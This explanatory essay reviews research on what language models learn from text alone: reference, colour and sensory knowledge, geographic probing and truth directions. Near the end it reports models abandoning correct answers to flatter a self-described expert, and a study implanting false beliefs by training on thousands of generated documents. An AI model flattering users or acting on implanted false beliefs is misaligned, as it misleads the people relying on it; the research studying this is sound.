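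Text can supply the causal connection. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their word "uranium" still refers to uranium. The function is harder to supply, because next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the missing function mainly in a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers for truthfulness, among other things. This is reasonable, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a misconception, training reinforces it, and it is unclear whether the model's function is to state facts or to satisfy its raters.

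### Reference without structure, and structure without reference

Luke's case shows that someone can refer to a thing while being wrong about it. Thinkers with the same internal states can also refer to different things. Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, who know the world only through text. The one on Earth refers to H₂O by "water", and the other refers to XYZ. Their internal states and their answers are the same, so no probe or conversation could reveal the difference.

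A similar example shows why text alone cannot determine what a word refers to. A perfect mirror image of our world, with mirrored laws of physics, would produce exactly the same text, but "left" there would refer to what we call right. A model trained on that text could learn everything about how left relates to right, to maps and to the hands people write with, but nothing in its training would show which world the text came from. Its directions would be correct in either world.

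In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning lies mostly in relations of this kind. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as a barcode. People would still recognise it as a stamp by its role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning without an object to point to. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others, so in their view the octopus knows some of what "coconut" means.

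They also explain why text might reveal these roles. People's concepts produce text as gravity produces the moon's motion, and physicists can work back from that motion to a theory of gravity. The comparison is less reassuring than intended, because the transformer trained on orbits made accurate predictions but showed little sign of having learned Newton's law. Text covers far more varied situations, which should rule out more wrong theories, but whether it rules out enough depends on the subject.

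Coelho Mollo and Millière object that any number of networks of concepts could be internally consistent, so something more than consistency must determine which one fits our world. They are right about reference, as the mirror world shows. But text can help determine which network has the right structure. A network of definitions in which wood sinks may be consistent, but it will predict accounts of shipwrecks badly.

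Chalmers asks what a mind without senses could think. He argues that even a mind with no input at all could do arithmetic and think "I think, therefore I am". If it could also read and write, it could learn history and science from what others told it, and refer to Barack Obama much as people do who have only read about him. It would know the world mainly through structure, and would only partly understand colours or riding a bicycle. This is a good reply to the claim that thought requires senses. But Chalmers does not argue that language models think, and even if such a mind is possible, next-token prediction might not produce one.

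### Whether people are the simplest explanation of text

*The case for GPT understanding language, by way of understanding the world*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that modelling is transitive and also compares text with vision. It imagines VisionPredictor, a program that learns to predict the next image from earlier ones. Its data are patches of colour, which are as meaningless in themselves as words are to the octopus. Most people would accept that the program had formed some notion of chairs and trees, because those explain how the patches change. The author sees no reason to treat text differently, and suspects that people do so because they imagine learning from very little of it. Someone who hears only that all qubos are shrimbos learns almost nothing about either, but might learn much more from billions of sentences.

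A commenter replied that images have a simple explanation, unlike text. If something looks like a rock from both sides, the simplest explanation is that it is a rock. But a learner that began with only tokens and no idea that people exist would have no reason to infer human minds and their world, because some simpler random process might explain the tokens.

But simplicity has to be weighed against accuracy. One standard way is to add the number of bits needed to describe a model to the number needed to encode the data with the model's help, and to prefer the model with the smaller total. Suppose a model of people and their world takes a billion more bits to describe than a model of word patterns, but saves a hundredth of a bit on each token. After 100 billion tokens, the savings equal the extra billion bits. After ten trillion, they are a hundred times as large. The complexity of human life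 is therefore a weaker objection when there is a lot of text, provided that modelling human life improves prediction.

Tracking the events a text describes should often help a model predict what comes next. A program that uses only the last few words cannot take into account that a character who died in chapter two is unlikely to speak in chapter ten. Text can also provide separate observations of one event, something like the two sides of the rock. After an earthquake, newspapers, diaries and insurance claims in several languages all change at once, and a single event explains this more simply than a separate coincidence in each. The inference is riskier than with rocks, because a hundred newspapers may have copied one agency's report, including its mistakes.

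Images are easier to interpret than text, as the commenter says, because light follows fixed rules, unlike writers. But images are also ambiguous. A film of a model village can match a film of a real one frame by frame if the camera's movements are scaled down to match. VisionPredictor also can't pick up the rock or drop it, which is how the commenter would settle doubts about it.

Even if people and their world were the simplest accurate explanation of text, a model might not learn it. The essay assumes that training will produce a world model if nothing else predicts well enough, but the chess networks predicted ordinary games well without fully learning the rules.

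## Learning about colour and other senses from text

Colour should be one of the hardest things to learn from text, because only sight detects it. The philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" meant their texture.

We can check whether people can learn about colour from language by studying those born blind. Unlike a text-trained model, they can touch things and ask questions, but most of what they know about colour must come from language.

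### What people born blind know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave the names of 30 animals to 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults. The participants sorted the names into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated what share of each group had put the two in the same pile. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people reliably put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but blind people made no such groups.

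Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that flamingos are birds can work out that they have feathers, but not that they are pink. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been the easiest of the three features, because sighted people named their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied.

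The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted participants said skin. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, and 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said skin.

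Later in 2019, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan) proposed a simpler source for this knowledge. It used programs that give each word a vector, a list of numbers, by learning to predict which words appear near it. The distances between the animals' vectors correlated with how both groups had sorted the animals, though much less for colour than for shape. The vectors also predicted, well above chance, whether an animal has scales, skin, fur or feathers. This might work partly because words for things that look alike tend to occur in similar contexts, as *Distributional Learning of Appearance* (Griffin, Wahab and Newell, 2013) had hypothesised.

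Kim, Elli and Bedny's reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), points out that blind and sighted people agree with each other more than either group agrees with the program, and that the program made errors no person made, such as predicting that goldfish have feathers. They accept that language is a major source of the knowledge and dispute only how people extract it. This question may matter less for a text-trained model than for people. A program that places ostriches near other birds and then predicts feathers has done something close to inferring an animal's appearance from its kind, even if nobody built in a separate step for it.

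Both sides also found that language conveys animal colours poorly. The title of the letter by Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) goes further and states that sighted people's language is "not helpful" to blind people for learning typical animal colours.

Colour is easier to infer when there is a reason for it. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. A fairy tale book has many because it has to attract children, and an instruction manual has few. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted participants.

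People can also know an object's colour without using it to classify the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

### Colour words in text-only models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested three language models trained only on text: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' vectors for 18 common colour words with the words' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They located each word in that space using the answers of 51 people who had named 330 colour samples.

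The researchers first tested whether colours that look alike also have similar vectors. When they put each colour word in the same set of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings. This means that if you pick two pairs of colours at random, BERT and CIELAB rate the same pair as more alike roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement is real but weak. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours, and an older method that gives each word one fixed vector scored 0.23.

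In the second test, a linear probe predicted a sample's position in CIELAB from the models' vectors. It explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation than it did when the researchers shuffled the positions. Human naming data may explain most of this apparently stronger result. To represent a sample, the researchers averaged the vectors of all the words people had used for it, so a greenish blue that half the people called "blue" and half called "green" fell midway between the two words' vectors. With only 18 words and about a thousand numbers in each vector, a probe can learn a separate position for each word and fill in the colours between them, even if the vectors are random. Simple counts of neighbouring words scored 70 to 72 points on the same test, which fits this explanation. Replacing the words' vectors with random ones could reveal this problem, which shuffling the positions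 could not.

The first test avoids this problem. In it, warm colours matched CIELAB better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues suggest this is because warm colours more often belong to objects that people discuss, and cool ones to backgrounds. Colour words matched less well if they often occurred in fixed phrases, like "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better if they described many different things. Sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" gave no clear advantage, although they resemble the assertions that Merrill and colleagues expected to help a learner.

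None of this shows that the models use the structure. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) cites research in which language models read a random walk through a set of linked states. The models formed a representation of how the states were connected but largely failed to use it.

### Similarity judgments in six senses

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models by asking them to rate how similar two stimuli are, rather than by examining vectors. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images. Each colour prompt contained three examples of human ratings and two hex codes to compare, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with people's judgments.

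| Sense | What people compared | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | Recorded speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

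The score for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.63, which limits how closely any model could match the data. The pitch ratings reflected more than how near two notes were. The models, including GPT-3, also rated notes an octave apart as especially alike, as people do. When the researchers used GPT-3's ratings to place similar notes close together, the notes formed the same spiral that psychologists use to describe human pitch perception.

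Numbers can specify the stimuli in the three senses with the highest scores. The tones used for loudness differed only in decibels, so subtracting one level from the other would give a good estimate of their similarity. Introductions to music theory explain that an octave is a frequency ratio of two to one. The models may therefore have learned these similarities from explicit statements, without inferring them from how people describe sounds. This is still learning from text, but it suggests that the lower scores are a better guide to what models can learn about senses that people seldom measure.

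Marjieh and colleagues tested this for colour by changing GPT-4's input. The correlation was 0.79 when they replaced hex codes with the nearest standard colour names, so arithmetic on the codes was not essential. It was 0.53 with words that people associated with each colour, and 0.77 with images of the colours, slightly lower than with colour names. But GPT-4 had seen images in training, so these results do not show what a model can learn from text alone. The best evidence for that comes from the two text-only models, which, like all the others, had correlations above 0.6 for colour.

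A naming task showed that the models had learned human categories as well as similarities. Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the distinction when prompted in Russian. The models did not match people exactly, though, and in English "turquoise" was GPT-4's most common name for 46 of the 330 colours, compared with 15 for people.

### From abstract to bodily features

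Colour and pitch are unusually well documented. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting, pleasant or concrete the thing named by the word is. Six covered how much people experience it through each sense, such as smell, and five covered movements of parts of the body, such as the legs or torso. The models included GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which had trained only on text, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which had also trained on images.

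The researchers asked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. The table shows how many scales each model passed.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

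One explanation is that people seldom write about what their bodies are doing. A recipe writer will tell you to knead the dough but not what your shoulders do. Xu and colleagues also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

The benefit of images is harder to establish. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images. Its taste ratings also matched people's ratings almost exactly as well as people's ratings matched each other, although photographs do not record taste. For Gemini and PaLM, the relationship with vision accounted for only 26% of the variation, and Gemini passed no sensory scales despite being trained on images. A fair test would train two otherwise identical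 models, one with images and one without.

Results also depend on how researchers question the models. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts, and found that their lists differed greatly from people's in how much they drew on the senses, emotions and social life. Xu and colleagues' models did best on scales that did not mention the senses, but a model can rate an abstract word much as people do and still describe it differently. Two of the newer models in *The Grounding Gap* had internal features related to the kinds of experience missing from their lists, so they may encode more about these than the lists show. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes attempts to predict people's sensory ratings directly from models' internal representations, with varying success.

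### Learning to see after learning to read

A more practical test is whether training on text helps a model when it later receives images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models of the same size, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, law or food writing. They then attached each model to the same image encoder, a network that converts pictures into vectors, and trained each model on captioned images and questions about pictures.

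The kind of text mattered. The models that did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging where they are had been trained on code, mathematics or academic papers, or on writing about art and food. When the researchers varied the mixture, adding text that involved reasoning kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. A little text describing how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Recognising what is in a picture depended more on the image encoder and the later training with images. The best text for that was a general collection of web pages, possibly because it mentions so many things.

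This suggests that training on text improves a model's reasoning about images more than its perception of them. The effects were modest, though, with average accuracy ranging from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures of reasoning and visual text that Han and colleagues searched. They used a single random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. They also found that models can answer some visual questions by guessing from the words alone, so better reading could raise the scores without better vision.

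*Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) found a larger benefit in an image-retrieval task. A model that started from weights learned from text scored 87.2%, compared with 72.3% for a model that did not. The first model may have learned something about the visual world from text, or pretraining may only have made the network easier to train on any later task. Pretraining another network on text with the words in random order would help to distinguish these explanations.

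### What writers leave out

What a model learns from text can also interfere with how it interprets images. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes models that report four legs when shown a picture of a three-legged dog. Text contains many general statements about what dogs and birds are like, and the models rely on these instead of the image.

Typical colours pose the opposite problem, because people often don't mention them and tend to report what is unusual or useful instead. Researchers call this reporting bias. Suppose that 95% of sheep in a region are white and 5% are black, and that writers mention the colour of 1 in 100 white sheep but half of the black ones. About 72% of the sheep whose colour appears in print will then be black. The same proportion would appear in text from a region where 72% of sheep are black and writers mention every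 colour equally often, so counting more sentences cannot distinguish the two regions.

In 2021 Cory Paik and colleagues measured this bias in *The World of an Octopus*, whose title refers to Bender and Koller's thought experiment. They asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared the answers with the colours mentioned in text and those predicted by language models. The models' predictions matched the text more closely than they matched people's answers. Models also trained on images were less affected. An earlier study of Wikipedia sentences, which Abdou and colleagues cite, found that language models could predict the colours of things to some extent but tended to overgeneralise.

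A learner could still recover the true proportions of colours despite this bias if it knew how often writers mention each colour when it occurs. It would divide the number of mentions of each colour by that rate. Text offers some clues to these rates. For example, people call an embarrassing relative the black sheep of the family, which makes sense only if black sheep are uncommon.

### Which colour is which

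Even a learner that knew exactly how similar every pair of colours looks might not know which colour each word refers to. Imagine 12 hues spaced evenly around a circle and numbered from 0 to 11, with red at 0, green at 4 and blue at 8. The number of steps between hues *j* and *k* is

*d*(*j*, *k*) = min(|*j* − *k*|, 12 − |*j* − *k*|).

If every word moves four places round the circle, "red" refers to green, "green" to blue and "blue" to red, but all the distances stay the same. There are 12 possible rotations, counting the one that moves nothing, and reversing the order of the hues gives 12 more. All 24 arrangements fit the similarities equally well. The correct assignment is therefore not identifiable from the similarities alone, but they do rule out all but 24 of the roughly 479 million ways to assign 12 words to 12 hues.

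A few examples would settle the rest. Once someone sees which hue is red, only two arrangements are possible, the correct one and its mirror image. Seeing a second hue is enough to tell them apart, unless it is directly opposite red.

Real colours are less symmetrical than this circle, which gives another way to break the tie. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 100, CIELAB gives the pure yellow of a computer screen a lightness of about 97 and the pure blue about 32. A rotation that put yellow where blue belongs would place yellow too close to black and too far from white. A photographic negative avoids this error because it swaps black with white as well as yellow with blue. But it also swaps red with cyan, and in CIELAB the red is about twice as far from grey as the cyan. A learner with accurate enough information about the similarities between colours could in principle work out the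 whole arrangement without seeing any of them.

The experiments described so far do not test this, because the researchers told the computer which word or code went with which colour before calculating a correlation. In 2024 Genji Kawakita and colleagues left that information out. They took similarity judgments for 93 colours and applied an algorithm that matches one set of items to another using only the similarities within each set. Judgments by people with typical colour vision aligned very well with GPT-4's, and less well with those of the text-only GPT-3.5. The agreement in BERT's vectors is probably too weak for this kind of matching.

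Written facts can also show which colour each word refers to. Red light has a wavelength of about 700 nanometres and blue light about 450, so a reader with a spectrometer could find out which light people call red, even if no hue were lighter or more vivid than another. This check would not work in the mirror-image world discussed earlier, because its laws of physics are mirrored too.

In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could use a few examples to match colour words to colours. They gave models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 some colour names with the matching amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the names of other colours. In some trials, they rotated the colour space, so that every name referred to the wrong colour but the relationships between colours stayed the same. In others, they assigned the names at random. The largest GPT-3 model did better with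 rotated colours than with random ones, while the smaller models did poorly. The largest model could not have memorised the rotated codes, so it must have used information about how colours are related. It had apparently learned much of this from text, and a few examples were enough for it to begin matching those relationships to particular colours.

### Mary and the limits of description

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour and how people see it. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red, and that the physical facts are therefore not all the facts. Some philosophers reply that she gains only abilities, such as imagining red or recognising it at a glance.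 Others say that someone who really knew all the physical facts would learn nothing new on seeing red. Jackson later abandoned his conclusion.

Before Mary leaves the room, she knows the structure of colour without having experienced it. She knows that orange looks more like red than like green, and which wavelengths people call red. The experiments on language models test this kind of knowledge by comparing distances, ratings and names, so a good score does not show whether the model experiences anything. In one prompt, Xu and colleagues asked the model how exciting "human beings think each word is", which it could answer correctly from knowledge about people.

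Harder questions would not solve this. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, argues that any test of a text-only model has to put both the question and the answer into words. If words can express what is being tested, a model might have learned it from words, and if they cannot, nobody can write the test. One of his examples is a questionnaire doctors use to assess pain. Patients choose from words such as "throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating", which together describe a rhythm. A model could learn from text that these words belong together, and even which injuries they suggest, so its answers would not show whether it knew how such pain feels.

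Trott's argument applies to tests made only of words, but researchers can test knowledge of structure in other ways. They could connect a text-trained model to a camera and count how many labelled examples it needs before it names colours correctly. Mary could take a similar test on her first day outside. She might not be able to name the colour of a single red card, but with a full set of coloured cards she could look for the bright colour closest to white, call it yellow, and work out the others from there.

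## Inferring unstated facts and allowing for the people who wrote the text

Someone who knows how closely each colour resembles the others can almost work out which colour is which without seeing any of them. Distances between cities give similar clues about which city is which, and researchers have used them to test whether a language model can infer a fact that none of its training documents states.

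### A city known only by its distances

The distance from one known city places an unknown city on a circle. The distance from a second known city narrows it to the two points where the circles cross. For example, a place 5,840 km from New York and 3,210 km from Cairo could be Paris or a spot in the Pyrenees near Pamplona. These points are mirror images across the line from New York to Cairo, so any city on that line is equally far from both. The distance from a city off the line is enough to distinguish them. Moscow, for instance, is about 2,500 km from Paris and 3,100 km from the spot in the Pyrenees.

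In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sentences about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with each name replaced by a label such as "City 50337". A typical sentence gave the hidden city's distance from Santiago or said that it lay north of Kinshasa. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance.

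When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. When asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there, with wrong answers drawn from neighbouring countries, the models gave the correct dish a probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training sentences in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for an immediate answer, it did no better than its baseline, so the fine-tuned models had probably made the inference during training.

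When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even though its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The distances were probably sufficient, since in the main experiment each place came with distances to about 500 cities, enough to average out the random errors and locate it to within about 10 km. But GPT-3.5 started with a strong preference for famous cities, much as an unfolding algorithm starts with a guessed spectrum, and the measurements did not overcome it.

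The model was also told in its instructions that the labels stood for cities, and it had already been trained on a great deal of text about geography. It attached a new label to a place described in that text, which is easier than working out geography from nothing.

Another of their experiments used single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% reliability, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Every model favoured 80% when asked, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had been trained on. The models had therefore learned something from the flips that their most likely answer did not show. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a follow-up in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves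 risky, although no training example had described them that way.

### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, examined what information models contain about places before any such fine-tuning. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama-2 models. In the largest model, linear probes accounted for 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude and 84% of the variation in year of death. For places within New York City, the figure for location was only 36%.

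Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the model represented only which country each place is in, because the probe's training data would supply the countries' coordinates. They therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. These probes put places from the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself. They also found that fixing the value of a single neuron that tracked release dates changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

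Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with the older kind of program that gives each word one fixed vector. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates. Similar vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, accounted for 79%, compared with about 90% for a Llama-2 model on the same places. Knowing only the country would account for 96%. Within countries, the correlation between the Llama-2 probe's latitudes and the true ones was only about 0.35.

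Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe doesn't show whether a model has a map or only word associations. This weakens the claim that the network assembles a map, but it strengthens the case that text contains one, because the fixed vectors also come from text alone. The unnamed-city experiment is a better test of whether a model can use its geography. GPT-3.5's average error was 283 km for new cities more than 2,000 km from the hidden place. The error was larger for nearer cities, which is odd for a model with a good map, though Treutlein and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had trouble giving distances shorter than any it had trained on.

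Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how counting words can produce a map or a calendar. They found that the chance of two such words occurring close together in text is roughly

P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) *C*(*d*),

where *d* is the distance between the two places, or the time between the two dates, and *C* is a function of that distance alone. January therefore occurs near February more often than near June, and by about the same factor as June near July compared with November. The researchers prove that word vectors learned from statistics of this kind arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve. The circle remained when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. Many other words vary with the season, and they carry the same information. If "skiing" turns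 up near January and February, and "sunburn" near July and August, a learner can order the months without ever seeing two of them in one sentence.

A model can also represent events that its training text never describes. MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* reports that Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a model on over a million small programs for steering a robot round a grid, without showing it how the robot moved. Probes then recovered the robot's movements from the model's activity. To check that the probes were not running the programs themselves, they trained a new probe with the meanings of the commands swapped, so that "up" meant "down", and the new probe did worse. The experiment is close to the test that Bender and Koller considered unfair, in which a model learns from code and then has to run it. Rinard says the experiments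 do not show whether the model uses what the probes found.

### What could happen and what people write

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, asked whether models separate events that could happen from events that couldn't. For example, cooling a drink with ice is probable, with snow is improbable, with fire is impossible, and with yesterday is nonsensical. For each pair of categories, they took matching sentences, subtracted a model's activity on one from its activity on the other, and averaged the results to get a direction along which the two kinds of sentence should separate.

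On sentences from other studies, the directions worked better than the probabilities the models gave those sentences. The directions were about 85% accurate even at telling improbable events from impossible ones, according to Brown University's summary of the work, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* They were much less reliable in models with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

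The directions also reflected people's doubts. Of the people surveyed, 53% thought someone could stay awake for five days, and 5% thought someone could do so for five years. Predictions based on the directions in one model were 67% and 25%. Predictions based on sentence probability barely differed, at 63% and 60%. The direction separating improbable from impossible events also tracked how grammatical a sentence was and how easy it was to imagine, so it may not measure physical possibility alone.

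Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found that under some conditions every model they tested gave impossible sentences higher probabilities than merely unlikely ones. For example, a sentence about a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" received a higher probability than one about it getting a ticket from "the explorer", presumably because brakes often come up in writing about cars. This is consistent with Lepori and colleagues' findings, because a sentence's probability depends on what people choose to write as well as on what can happen. A model may therefore need to represent the two separately.

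### The writer as an instrument

GraphDOP learned how a satellite's viewing angle changes its readings, and a language model has a similar task with every writer. If *s* is the situation and *a* is the author, the probability of a text *x* is

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *s*, *a*) P(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all situations and authors. The first factor is the observation operator. It covers mistakes, lies, fiction and everything an author leaves out, so predicting the text well requires some model of both *s* and *a*.

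Readers of stories often have to separate the facts from what a character believes. Suppose Anna locks her bicycle in the shed, a thief takes it, and she goes to fetch it the next morning, believing it is still there. A model that tracked only her belief would predict that she rides off, whereas one that also tracked the bicycle would predict that she finds it gone. In writing, as in life, people tend to discover such mistakes, so representing the facts should help a model predict the next token. It helps less when no later text corrects the mistake.

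A reader can even work out whom to trust without an answer key. Suppose that three almanacs answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and that they are right 95%, 90% and 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the first two agree on 86% of the questions, the first and third on 59%, and the second and third on 58%. Write *pᵢ* for the accuracy of almanac *i*, *qᵢ* for 2*pᵢ* − 1, and *Aᵢⱼ* for the rate at which two almanacs agree. Then

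2*Aᵢⱼ* − 1 = *qᵢqⱼ*.

The three agreement rates give 0.72, 0.18 and 0.16, so *q*₁² is 0.72 × 0.18 / 0.16 = 0.81. Then *q*₁ is 0.9, and the first almanac is 95% accurate.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Almanacs that were right only 5%, 10% and 40% of the time would agree just as often, so the reader has to assume that the almanacs are usually right. And if the almanacs had copied their mistakes from a common source, the calculation would overestimate their accuracy.

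Models may pick up clues of this sort because reliable statements tend to occur together. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts. Its activity later came to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that real models do this by recognising groups of writers. For example, encyclopedias and scientific journals share features of style, so a model could learn that people who write in that style are usually accurate and apply this to a new topic.

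### Looking for truth inside a model

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and that the same probe often worked on new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with what the wording alone would predict. A probe trained on statements comparing numbers was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where wording alone gives 49%. This is good evidence that the probe detected something more general than phrasing.

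In the same comparison, the probe failed when it was trained only on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. Its accuracy was 7% in one model, far worse than guessing, and 55% in a larger one. The probe had probably learned to detect whether the first number was larger, which makes a statement true in the training set and false in the test set.

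Negation causes a similar problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of several models on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In a Llama model, the probes at early layers mislabeled nearly every negated sentence, while those at middle layers handled negation well, so a probe at a single layer can mislead us about the whole model. The truth directions were also less reliable when the model had to count or do several steps of arithmetic, and they changed when the prompt asked the model to judge whether a statement was correct.

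Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did badly when a model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Given one honest and one dishonest answer, they ranked the honest one higher only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did detect this flattery, so the information was present in the model.

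The gap was smaller in models trained only on text prediction. In the largest Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 74% on flattery before the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and 62% after it. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity along directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation to produce its answers.

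### Learning whom to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past accuracy affects how much a model learns from it. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a model on questions and answers about them. The training data also included statements of who each name stood for, each marked with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always matched the answers, and statements with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements alone, all correct, and it learned more from those with the first tag.

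The effect was small, and in one test the model learned even more from statements with a tag it had never seen. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability much as the models in the unnamed-city experiment inferred a location, by finding an explanation that fits many separate examples.

Training on enough false text easily overcomes this caution. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on 40,000 generated documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way applied the false claims to new tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept to them when a second model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following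 an inverse cube law, were much less stable.

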